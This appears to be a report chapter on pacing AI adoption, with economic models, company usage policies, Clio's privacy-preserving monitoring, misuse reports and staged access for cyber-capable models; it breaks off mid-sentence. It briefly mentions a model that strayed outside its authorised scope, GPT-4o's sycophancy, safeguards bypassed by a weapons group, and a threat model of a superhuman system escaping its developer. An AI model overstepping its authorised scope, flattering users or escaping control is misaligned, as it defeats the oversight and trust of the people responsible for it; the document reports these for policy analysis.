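In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of them can't switch back. Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less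 likely.

Let $\mu$ be the probability that a disaster will ever come, and $\lambda$ the rate at which it arrives if it is coming. While nothing goes wrong, Bayes' rule gives

$$\dot{\mu} = -\lambda\mu(1-\mu)$$

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a probability of $\mu = 20\%$ that a disaster is coming. They set $\lambda = 0.05$, so the disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. This probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

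Sector $i$ should switch to the new technology when

$$\alpha_i Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta_i\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O} + \frac{(\delta_i-\alpha_i)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

The left side is the extra output from switching now. $Q_N$ and $Q_O$ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and $\alpha_i$ measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, $\mu\lambda$ is the rate at which society expects a disaster, and $\eta_i$ is the probability that the sector would then be stuck. The bracket is the loss from being stuck, because the sector loses the old technology's output and suffers damage ($\delta_i$) beyond anything the new technology produces. The terms $\rho - g_O$ and $\rho - g_N$ convert those yearly losses into a present value, where $\rho$ is the discount rate and $g_O$ and $g_N$ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

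As years pass without a disaster, $\mu$ falls and the new technology becomes the better choice, so every sector eventually switches to it. If the sectors differ only in how much damage they would suffer, those that would suffer least switch first. Adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

The economists illustrate this with an old technology that grows at 2% a year, a discount rate of 4%, a one-in-two chance of being stuck, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, the condition above holds for no sector until about year 18, and full adoption takes about 40 years. If it grows at 3.8%, adoption starts earlier, at about year 9, but full adoption takes almost 60 years.

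A technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly if the damage it could do is larger than its output. One reason is that the damage grows with the technology's capability, so being stuck with it is worse. The other is that most of its benefits lie far in the future, so the loss from waiting a few years is small compared with the benefit of avoiding a disaster. When the damage is smaller than the output, faster improvement favours faster adoption, although adoption should still be gradual.

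The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% starting risk by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser harms. They also rule out growth above the discount rate, which excludes the explosive growth some people expect from AI. Most importantly, they assume that society learns at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. They argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but accept that people might learn something from early use in a few sectors. They also note that faster adoption may be best if regulation or anything else can prevent misuse. Good norms of use are therefore partly a substitute for delay.

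Companies left to themselves would adopt AI too early, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve on having no rules by letting low-damage sectors choose freely and barring the others until a set date. To do so, the regulator needs at least a rough idea of which sectors are dangerous.

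### When only use reveals the harm

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, a paper that the journal *Economic Policy* published in 2025, makes the opposite assumption about learning. A planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit $b$ per period and, if the AI is harmful, damage $d$, which is larger than $b$. The planner discovers the harm with a probability equal to $x_1$, the share of full adoption in the first period. No use teaches nothing, and full use reveals everything. If the first period passes without bad news, the probability of harm falls from $\mu$ to

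$$\tilde{\mu} = \frac{\mu(1-x_1)}{\mu(1-x_1)+(1-\mu)}$$

Suppose first that the planner can undo adoption. Adopting fully has an expected value of $b-\mu d$ in the first period. In the second, the planner keeps the AI only if it proved safe, which adds $\beta(1-\mu)b$, where $\beta$ is the weight given to the future. The total is positive when

$$\mu < \frac{(1+\beta)b}{d+\beta b}$$

(The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in its proof require a plus.) With $b = 10$, $d = 100$ and $\beta = 1$, adoption without learning is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 10%. Learning raises that limit to about 18%, so a planner who expects to lose in the first period may adopt anyway to find out whether the technology is harmful. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* describes the precautionary argument as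 "turned on its head".

That conclusion weakens if the planner can't undo adoption. With the same numbers, if no learning were possible, a planner who puts the probability of harm at 9% would adopt fully, and one who puts it at 11% would adopt nothing. When they can learn, Gans's payoffs imply that the first should start at about 56% of full adoption and the second at about 45%.

Gans also considers "lab learning", in which research detects harm with a fixed probability whatever the level of use. Wider adoption then doesn't make harm easier to detect. If people can reverse adoption, research doesn't change how much they should adopt at first. If they can't, an optimistic planner should hold back, which is close to what Acemoglu and Lensman recommend.

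The right assumption depends on the harm. Gans expects laboratory tests to work well when the same processes operate inside and outside the laboratory, as with medicines and building materials, and less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but change how people behave once a whole country uses it. Generative AI might discourage students at first by making assessment harder, then help them through personalised teaching, so a short study could keep a useful tool out of schools. In a later article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while people can still limit the damage.

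Whether to wait then depends heavily on how much a small experiment reveals. Guerreiro and colleagues give the probability that a test on $m$ users produces useful information as $(m/\kappa)^a$, where $\kappa$ is the number of users needed for certainty and $a$ is less than 1. If $a = 0.5$, a test on $\kappa/10$ users works only about 32% of the time. If $a$ is close to zero, a handful of users is nearly enough. If $\kappa$ is the whole population, no test on only part of it is certain to work. A trial can also fail because it measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI's did with GPT-4o.

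Guerreiro and colleagues find limited tests most valuable when uncertainty is high and people can reverse deployment. They propose approval in two stages because developers may be too optimistic about risks and regulators can't see what developers believe. The regulator first allows release or requires a limited test. After a test, it permits wider release or makes the developer withdraw the system.

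*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI, run a pilot or wait. Running a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the expected value of the skills it builds is greater than its cost. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, counts only returns to the firm making the choice, so a pilot could be worthwhile for that firm while putting outsiders at risk.

### Speed limits

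*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In the paper, a firm scales up a technology over time, and both greater scale and the passage of time can reveal whether the technology is harmful. A regulator wants to influence the firm but doesn't know what the firm has learned in private.

Their proposal is an adaptive speed limit. In each period $t$ the regulator sets a cap $\bar{\ell}_t$ on the scale $\ell_t$ that the technology may reach. The cap can stay the same or rise, but never falls, and how much it rises depends on what the regulator has learned. The firm pays nothing if it stays under the cap, and going over carries an infinite penalty:

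$$\phi_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \ell_t \le \bar{\ell}_t \\ +\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To find the caps, the regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it ran the project itself, with only its own information. The economists call this the direct control problem. The firm is then allowed to go slower than that path, but not faster.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this policy:

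- **Theorem 1.** The speed limit gives society the best possible worst-case result, whatever the firm privately learns. This remains true if the regulator is also unsure of the firm's preferences.
- **Theorem 2.** If the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the speed limit is the only policy that gives this guarantee under both kinds of uncertainty and is also time-consistent. Time-consistent means that the regulator never reaches a point where some other policy would do at least as well against every possible firm and better against some.

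Both theorems rest on strong assumptions: that the technology is either beneficial at every scale or harmful at every scale, that its scale can never go down, and that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator. They also require the firm's payoff to be an increasing convex function of society's payoff, so the firm gains disproportionately from success or feels less of the harm than society does.

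The last two assumptions explain why a simple cap works. Because the firm is more eager than society to scale up, it would stay below the cap only for a good reason, such as bad news that only it knows, and society would then want it to be cautious too. The regulator therefore only needs to stop the firm from exceeding the cap.

To set the limit, a regulator would have to know or estimate several things:

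- It needs a starting probability that the technology is harmful.
- It needs the benefits and harms to society at each scale.
- It has to predict how much it will learn from each increase in scale and from each period of waiting.
- It has to decide how much weight to give the future.

The regulator would also need a way to measure scale and detect violations. For AI, scale could mean the number of users, the computing power behind a model, or how much the model may do without supervision, and each would lead to a different cap. The regulator does not have to discover the firm's secrets, which is an advantage. But the guarantee is only as reliable as the regulator's own estimates, and no regulator has reliable estimates for frontier AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them.

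Koh and Sanguanmoo's earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), explains why they prefer a hard cap to a tax. They worry about "weak optimism", in which a firm becomes just confident enough to continue when the regulator, with the same beliefs, would stop. This can happen when harms are rare and extreme, such as a pandemic or a market crash, because each quiet period makes the technology look safer. Under an ordinary tax, losses in the worst case have no upper bound. A hard cap stops the firm however confident it has become. If the regulator is learning too, the cap should move only when the regulator's own beliefs change, so the regulator's expertise matters a great deal.

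Waiting can also make a technology safer. In an extension of their 2026 model, Koh and Sanguanmoo let a harmful technology become beneficial over time as people develop safeguards and institutions, which is harder at larger scales. People can then also use the wait to write and test norms of use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines the related question of how to pace AI when the productivity of safety work is uncertain.

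The two economists' view is compatible with fast development. Looking back, they say the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments "seems premature", because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. In their model, a regulator that expects large benefits and quick learning from use would set a high limit.

### A worked example

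This example uses invented numbers to show how these assumptions change the answer. A developer has a new system and must plan for two periods, which count equally. The system is harmful with probability 0.1. In full use, it produces a gain of 10 per period if it is safe and a loss of 200 per period if it is harmful. The losses continue even after the developer withdraws the system.

The developer has four choices. It can release the system now, never release it, wait one period while researchers study it, or run a pilot at one-tenth scale. If the system is harmful, the research detects this with probability 0.6 and the pilot with probability 0.8. Neither raises false alarms. After a wait or a pilot, the developer releases the system fully unless it has found harm.

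| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 9 − 20 = −11 | 9 − 20 = −11 | −22 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | 9 − 8 = +1 | +1 |
| Pilot, if harm scales with use | 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 | 9 − 4 − 1.6 = +3.4 | +2.3 |
| Pilot, if even the pilot causes the full harm | 0.9 − 20 = −19.1 | 9 − 20 = −11 | −30.1 |

The 9 is the expected benefit of full use ($0.9 \times 10$), and the 20 is its expected harm ($0.1 \times 200$). After a wait, the probability that the system is harmful and researchers have missed it is $0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$, so the expected harm from releasing it is $0.04 \times 200 = 8$. When harm scales with use, the pilot reduces the chance of releasing a harmful system to 0.02, for an expected harm of $0.02 \times 200 = 4$. The remaining 1.6 is the expected harm from damage that starts during the pilot and can't be stopped.

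If harm is proportional to use, the pilot is the best choice. If a harmful system does all its damage as soon as anyone uses it, the pilot is the worst choice, because it causes as much harm as immediate release and brings less benefit. The pilot involves a tenth of full use, so it causes 10% of the full harm in the first case, but waiting is better if it causes more than about 14%.

The comparison also depends on whether withdrawing the system would stop the damage. If it would, the pilot would be worth +3.9 and waiting would still be worth +1. Immediate release would improve from −22 to −2, assuming that full use always reveals a harmful system.

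The source of learning also matters. Waiting is no better than never releasing if nobody learns anything in the meantime. If research detected harm less than 55% of the time, the developer would do better never to release than to wait and then release. If it detected harm more than about 67% of the time, waiting would be better than the pilot even when harm scales with use.

The right choice depends on whether harm grows with use, whether people can undo it, and whether they would learn about it from research or only from use.

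### Sorting real risks

These three tests give different advice for different risks. The answers below are judgements, and some are open to dispute.

| Risk | Does harm scale with use? | Can people undo it? | Where does learning come from? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot flatters its users | Roughly, user by user | The fault, yes; users' decisions, often not | Tests and use | Start small, then widen |
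| AI weakens learning in schools | Yes, with the number of pupils | Hard once schools depend on it | Mostly use | Pilot in a few schools |
| AI spreads disinformation | Yes, perhaps more than in proportion | Partly | Mostly wide use | Limit use and monitor it |
| AI helps with cyberattacks | Poorly; one skilled attacker may be enough | Partly, through repairs | Tests, and use by defenders | Trusted users first |
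| AI helps someone make a biological weapon | Poorly; one user may be enough | No | Controlled tests | Wait |
| People lose control of a superhuman system | Perhaps not at all | No | Disputed | Wait if the risk is real |

Schools are a good place to pilot AI, provided that someone has the authority to end the trial. Acemoglu and Lensman use schools as an example of irreversibility, because it may be impossible to remove language models from secondary education even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. But Gans's point also applies, since teachers and students will adapt in ways that no laboratory can reproduce. A trial in a few schools would reveal more about how they adapt than a ban in every school.

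For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the number of users matters less than who they are. A pilot with 1,000 members of the public could include one person who intends to do harm, while 1,000 vetted security staff probably would not. Careful selection can therefore keep the risk of a small pilot small, as it is for harms that grow with use. Safeguards can have the same effect if they reliably block dangerous requests. Several developers relied on such safeguards in 2025 for models with possible biological risks. Whether that was reasonable depends on how well the safeguards worked, because even a small failure might cause most of the harm. Open-weight release undermines both careful selection and safeguards.

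Loss of control is the hardest risk to classify. If a superhuman system could escape from the company that built it, even internal deployment could cause the full harm, and no pilot would be small enough to be safe. People who disagree with MIRI mostly doubt that the next system will be able to escape, or think developers will see warning signs in weaker ones.

A developer may also be unsure which kind of harm it faces. In the worked example, a developer that mistakes a harm that scales for one that doesn't loses 1.3, the difference between the pilot and waiting. If it makes the opposite mistake, it loses 31.1. With those numbers, waiting is better if there is more than about a 4% chance that the pilot would cause the full harm, but only if researchers use the wait to learn something.

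## How do companies write rules of use, and what makes them change?

A developer needs rules for its users on the day it releases a model, when professions and legislatures have seldom written any. It writes its own in a usage policy, which customers accept as part of their contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), for instance, include the policy for Claude, the company's family of models. A company can amend such a policy far faster than a legislature can amend a law, and can enforce it directly as long as the model runs on computers the company controls.

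### Whom the rules bind

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs to its products:

- people who type into the Claude app
- developers and businesses that build on Claude through its API
- customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider or an authorised reseller
- end users of a product that someone else has built on Claude

A shopper who asks a store's chatbot about a refund may be in the last group without knowing it. The store has to tell her she is talking to an AI, but it doesn't have to tell her the AI is Claude, so she may never see the rules she is supposed to follow. On Bicchieri's definition, rules that shoppers have never heard of can't be a social norm among them.

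Much of the burden therefore falls on the business between the AI company and the users. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a law firm's commentary, warns that a company with a customer-facing chatbot may be put at risk by its own users' behaviour. It advises such companies to check whether their terms cover user conduct that could put them in breach of the policy. Businesses must also make sure that any agents they deploy follow the policy when using browsers and other tools.

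### Bans, conditions and penalties

Some of Anthropic's bans, including those on malicious software, weapons development, fraud and sexual material involving children, apply to every user. Many others depend on permission. Looking for security flaws in a computer system breaks the policy unless the system's owner has authorised it. Tracking a person's activity also breaks it unless that person has agreed, as a bank customer might for fraud checks. The same request can therefore be legitimate from one user and forbidden from another, and it may not be clear from the conversation which case applies.

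Anthropic allows other uses under conditions. It lists 11 high-risk areas, among them medical and legal advice, credit, housing and employment. Before a business acts on Claude's recommendation about an individual in one of these areas, a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it. The business must also tell the individual that it used AI. Where the law permits, an insurer may skip the review if Claude recommends paying a claim in full, but not if it recommends paying only part of it.

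If hardware could injure people, a qualified person must be able to watch it and stop it at any time, and limits on its speed or force must work independently of the model. RobotCorp, the fictional robot maker in Barrett and colleagues' study, would avoid these conditions if it used Claude only to write code that a qualified person reviewed before any robot ran it. Anthropic does not specify how thorough that review must be.

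Anthropic can warn users who break the rules, or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. It now claims the right to do so if it suspects that someone "may have violated" the policy. An earlier version, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, read "If we learn that you have violated". The new wording lets the company act sooner, on weaker evidence. Anthropic can also agree on different restrictions with certain government customers, whose demands over military use have caused a separate dispute.

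### Learning from conversations

A company that hosts its model could learn how people use it by reading their conversations, but this would be slow and would invade their privacy. In 2024, Anthropic researchers led by Alex Tamkin described a partial solution called Clio, which shows analysts patterns across many conversations without showing them the conversations themselves. It works in five steps:

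1. A language model summarises each conversation in a sample, under instructions to leave out private details.
2. Another model converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm groups the summaries whose numbers are close together. Nobody has to choose the categories in advance.
4. A language model reads some of the summaries in each group and writes a title and description for it, again without private details.
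5. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and a model checks the rest for anything that might identify a person. Analysts then browse what remains, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones.

The third step is the most useful for people who write rules because it can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for, such as the medical spam that OpenAI hadn't expected from GPT-3's users. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that were using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. The violation was visible only in the pattern across accounts, and Anthropic removed the network. Clio also helped staff find harmless conversations that automated filters had flagged, such as requests for help with a CV.

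The minimum group size that protects privacy also hides rare events. A lone user asking how to modify a pathogen won't form a group, so companies also need classifiers to check individual conversations, and investigators to follow up on what the classifiers flag. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis, because only the company has the data.

Anthropic's investigators publish some of their findings. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released on 10 September, describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, and work on conventional weapons.

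The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance* summarises nine cases of alleged mass surveillance and six of weapons development from the report. In one surveillance case, two linked Iranian units with 16 Claude accounts claimed to have surveilled or profiled 6,388 people over a year. In one weapons case, a group in Yemen used Claude to develop software for a guided rocket and a long-range missile. The rocket's field test seems to have failed, and Anthropic found no evidence that the group had fielded a working weapon. Anthropic's safeguards had stopped many of the group's requests "but not all of them", according to a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations*.

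The biological cases were harder to judge, because some users were working scientists and Anthropic couldn't always tell whether their research was legitimate. Its measures included banning accounts, refusing requests outright, and directing some work to weaker models.

These reports are good evidence that certain kinds of misuse happen but poor evidence of how often, because Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical.

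### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic revises its usage policy about once a year. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, gives the reasons for the version that took effect on 12 November. Claude had begun to do longer and more independent work, customers had sent feedback, and investigators had seen new patterns of misuse. Anthropic describes most of the changes as clarifications.

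The new section on deceptive campaigns has the clearest link to a documented case. According to Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers*, Anthropic's investigators had found about 70 websites that posed as independent local news outlets but were linked to one advertising agency in France. The network published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages, most of which had few real readers. Anthropic removed the account and banned the organisation.

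Anthropic's rules already banned fake accounts and fake news sites, but the relevant passages were scattered across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Anthropic brought them together and applied them to commercial campaigns as well as political ones. It also named a practice that the 2025 text had not mentioned, planting material that hides its origin in the sources that search engines and AI systems use for their answers. Google already has a similar rule, which treats attempts to manipulate its AI answers as spam. Google can lower a website's ranking, while Anthropic can cut off the person writing the articles.

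Anthropic has relaxed its rules on political content twice. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) broadly banned campaigning and lobbying. The company explained and then narrowed that ban in its *Usage policy update* (2025). The newest version also drops the general ban on personalised campaign targeting, although Digital Trends' *You can argue with Claude, but don’t be a bully, says Anthropic* notes that campaigns still can't target voters through deception or by using their personal data.

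| In force from | Main restriction on political use | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | All campaigning and lobbying content | Nobody knew how AI-generated content would affect democracy |
| September 2025 | Deception, disruption, and voter or campaign targeting | The broad ban had obstructed policy research, civic education and political writing |
| November 2026 | Deception, impersonation and voter suppression | The ban on targeting had obstructed useful work, such as voting information in several languages |

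A cautious rule might sensibly change this way as people learn more, but the evidence behind the changes is one-sided. Users notice when a ban blocks their work and can complain, whereas voters may never find out that someone has used AI to manipulate them. Companies can therefore learn from complaints how a ban hinders users, but not how much harm it prevents.

Anthropic cited growing efforts to build surveillance systems that target political dissidents, and it now states explicitly that users may not track people without their consent, whether live or by analysing data collected earlier. Police may use Claude for legal research but not to decide or suggest whom to investigate, arrest or charge. After finding attempts to build guidance and control software for weapons, the company extended its weapons ban to the software and components that make weapons work.

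The changes to the rules on high-impact decisions are harder to interpret. Anthropic says that its requirements for high-risk recommendations haven't changed and that it rewrote the section to specify which recommendations it covers. But in 2025 it said that these requirements applied only when a model's output was "consumer-facing", and businesses had to disclose their use of AI only when they gave the output directly to an individual. Now businesses must tell anyone who is the subject of such a decision. This looks like a wider duty, because an employer that ranks job applicants with Claude would have to tell them so even if they never saw the ranking.

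In the same rewrite, Anthropic removed the automatic publication of journalistic content from its high-risk list. Search Engine Journal points out this change and notes that Anthropic gave no reason for it in its announcement. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, also noted the omission.

The most widely reported change was a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards Claude. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* quotes a statement in which Anthropic limits the ban to extreme cases with no discernible purpose and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. The main means of enforcement remains Claude's existing ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users.

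Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude can suffer. When it first let models end conversations, in August 2025, it called itself "highly uncertain" about their moral status and presented the feature as a precaution with little downside, as Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* recounts. Critics object that such rules encourage people to attribute feelings to software. Unlike the revision's other changes, which respond to observed misuse or customers' complaints, the ban on abusing Claude guards against a harm that may not exist.

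### OpenAI's 2025 revision

OpenAI's revision of 29 October 2025 brought all its products under a single set of rules. It forbade tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. It also required human review of automated high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, housing and insurance. Anthropic's conditions are similar, but the two companies differ on political uses. OpenAI's 2025 text banned political campaigning and lobbying altogether, whereas Anthropic had ended its own blanket ban a month earlier.

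After the revision, people on social media claimed that ChatGPT would no longer discuss health or the law. Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's work on health, replied that the model's behaviour had not changed. Users had mistaken a rule about how they may use ChatGPT's answers for a rule about which questions it will answer.

### Rules for the model

Developers write the second kind of rule in behaviour documents. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks the instructions a model receives. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the business that built the product, then the user's. A store can therefore limit its assistant to questions about orders, and a customer can't lift that limit, but neither can authorise help with a biological weapon. Anthropic's constitution, which the company rewrote in January 2026, has a few absolute prohibitions and otherwise explains the values Claude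 should apply with judgement.

Companies train their models to follow these documents. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model answers a request, criticises its answer against a written principle and rewrites it. Engineers train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its preferences become the reward for further training. OpenAI has used a different method, deliberative alignment, in which models learn to recall the relevant rules and reason about them before they answer.

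Neither publishing a usage policy nor training a model to follow rules guarantees compliance. GPT-4o became sycophantic even though the Model Spec prohibited sycophancy. But a rule trained into a model affects even people who have never read the usage policy, so it works more like a technical safeguard than a norm.

The public has had some influence on these documents. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. Roughly half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution, and the company later added a principle about respecting disability rights that came from this exercise. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to judge its models' answers, compared their views with the Model Spec, and changed some passages where the two differed. In both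 exercises, the company chose the questions and decided which suggestions to accept.

### Who can check the rules

Anthropic says it works with outside policymakers, subject experts and civil society groups on its usage policy. Marks & Clerk mention reports that Anthropic consulted religious scholars about morality and the possible moral standing of AI. Customers still have more leverage than any of these groups because they can take their business elsewhere, which a rejected job applicant ranked by an AI company's model can't do.

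In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Kevin Klyman of Stanford compared 30 developers' policies and counted 127 distinct restrictions. The number and kind of restrictions varied widely among developers, who seldom disclosed how they enforced them. This variety makes it harder for a common norm to form. If one company allows a campaign consultant to do something with its model that another company forbids, the consultant has little reason to regard either rule as a shared standard.

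Without enforcement data, outsiders can't tell whether a company is too lax or too strict. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10 million conversations break the rules, and that a classifier catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent conversations. It would find 99 violations and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of the flagged conversations would be real violations. The same problem arises whenever violations are rare. If a company acts on suspicion, whether it penalizes the right users depends largely on how its staff review flagged conversations. To judge that review, an auditor would need figures on flags, suspensions and successful appeals, as well as a sample of cases.

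Mistakes can have consequences beyond a lost account. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*, a hostile article that relies on reporting by The Verge, describes a Florida woman who faces up to 15 years in prison after Anthropic gave her messages to the police. The case shows how much can depend on a private company's judgement, though the article doesn't establish that Anthropic was wrong to report her. Marks & Clerk call self-regulation by contract a positive step and ask whether governments need to take over.

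### When users can download the model

A company that hosts its model can close the accounts of people who break its rules. If it releases the model's weights, it can set rules only through a licence, which people accept when they download the model. Meta's licences for its Llama models include an acceptable use policy. The original licence for Stable Diffusion also required anyone who passed on the model, or a modified version of it, to pass on the use restrictions. Other developers set few conditions. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that doesn't restrict what people use the model for.

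Enforcing a licence is difficult at every stage. The developer has to learn of a breach from someone else, then identify the person responsible and sue, perhaps in a country whose courts won't help. Someone who got the model from a third party may never have agreed to the terms. The developer could try copyright instead, but lawyers disagree about whether it protects a model's parameters.

In 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called this use unauthorised, but it couldn't take the model back. When Anthropic found a user in China modelling attacks on air defences in Taiwan, it banned the accounts.

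Licences for open-weight models influence companies with lawyers and reputations to protect, and cloud providers can enforce the terms against customers who run the models on their servers. But the people most likely to cause serious harm have the least reason to comply. A developer can write a stricter licence for its next model, but copies of the old one stay in circulation under the old terms, so the developer has to get the rules right before it publishes the weights.

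## Can access be widened in steps, so that rules are ready first?

A developer that hosts its model can let people in gradually, while publishing the weights leaves it unable to recall the model to correct its rules. Under staged access, the developer opens one system to wider groups of users in steps, basing each step on what it learned from the last. In 2019 OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 mostly by model size, publishing larger versions over nine months. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each had a powerful model that they thought could help attackers break into computers, so they limited who could use it or what it would do.

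The extra time from staged access helps only if people use it to prepare. A plan must therefore specify who gets the system first, what they will do with their early access, what evidence is needed to widen access further, and who will judge that evidence.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Human error and a misconfigured publishing system exposed an Anthropic blog post about Claude Mythos before the company meant to announce the model. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the post's warning that coming models could exploit software flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders".

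On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give selected organisations, but not the public, access to the model, called Claude Mythos Preview. Nolan (2026) reported that the company was concerned that Mythos would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners for the programme, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. According to Particle News, more than 40 other groups that maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million for the security of open-source software.

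Attackers and defenders look for the same software flaws, so it matters who gets access first. Once a software maker has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the fix, an attacker who later gets an equally good model gains nothing by finding that flaw. Giving defenders access a few months earlier can therefore bring a lasting benefit. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years.

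In a later update, Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck was now verifying flaws, disclosing them to the people responsible and patching them, rather than finding them. Suppose the partners find 10,000 flaws and software makers can verify and fix 1,500 a month. After four months, 4,000 are still unfixed. A model that searches twice as fast wouldn't reduce that number, but doubling the rate of repair would clear the whole list in under four months. Many partners now address this bottleneck by using Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new software before release.

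Those habits are also becoming norms for using the model. A few dozen firms that depend on one another's code can see whether the others check their software with the model and report what they find, so they have some of the experience Bicchieri thinks a norm needs. Anthropic says it wants to help the industry create new standards for "the era of powerful cyber models". But these norms are for professional defenders, and they don't cover what a student or a small business may reasonably ask such a model to do.

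Particle News reported that Anthropic was holding back a public release of Mythos until it had designed new safeguards. This condition applied to the model, not to the software it could attack, so Anthropic could meet it while many flaws in that software remained unfixed. KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* reports that a version of Mythos reached the public several months later. Anthropic had chosen the partners, set the condition and decided when the condition was met.

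### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI warned on 7 August 2026 that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, and paused some of the work on it. Later that month, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that many Astra- and cyber-related research workloads would stay paused until they could meet a tougher security standard.

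OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its warning, but held back the strongest cyber functions. Anthropic had given only some users access to Mythos. OpenAI also restricted access by function, so that ordinary customers could use most of Astra's functions without the ones that worried the company. On 5 November it introduced a separate product, GPT-6 Cyber, which its *Safety* newsroom page describes as an advance in "aligned cybersecurity agents".

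Releasing a model with some functions blocked lets far more people benefit early, and the developer learns how the public uses the rest of the system. This works only if the block is effective. A programmer who asks why a piece of code crashes may be trying to fix it or looking for a way to attack it, and the model needs much the same skill to answer in either case. Blocking too few requests gives attackers what the developer meant to withhold, but blocking too many obstructs people who are fixing their own software.

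The rules for Astra were also still changing as its release approached. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds. The thresholds helped by prompting the company to stop and look, even three years after they were written, but it was less settled what the company should do once a model had crossed one. Release was not automatic, as OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which tended to stray outside its authorised scope.

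### How long a head start lasts

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner calls the time before a dangerous capability spreads an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare for it. She was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models.

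Toner argues that training the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive, but reproducing a given level of performance quickly gets cheaper once someone has reached it. The ability to help a novice attack a power grid is just as dangerous when it is no longer state of the art. A government that wanted to restrict it permanently would have to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller computers. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to suspect anyone who owned a large plot of land. She concludes that a short delay is worthwhile if people use it to prepare, but that a permanent ban would be invasive and ineffective.

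The buffer can be written as

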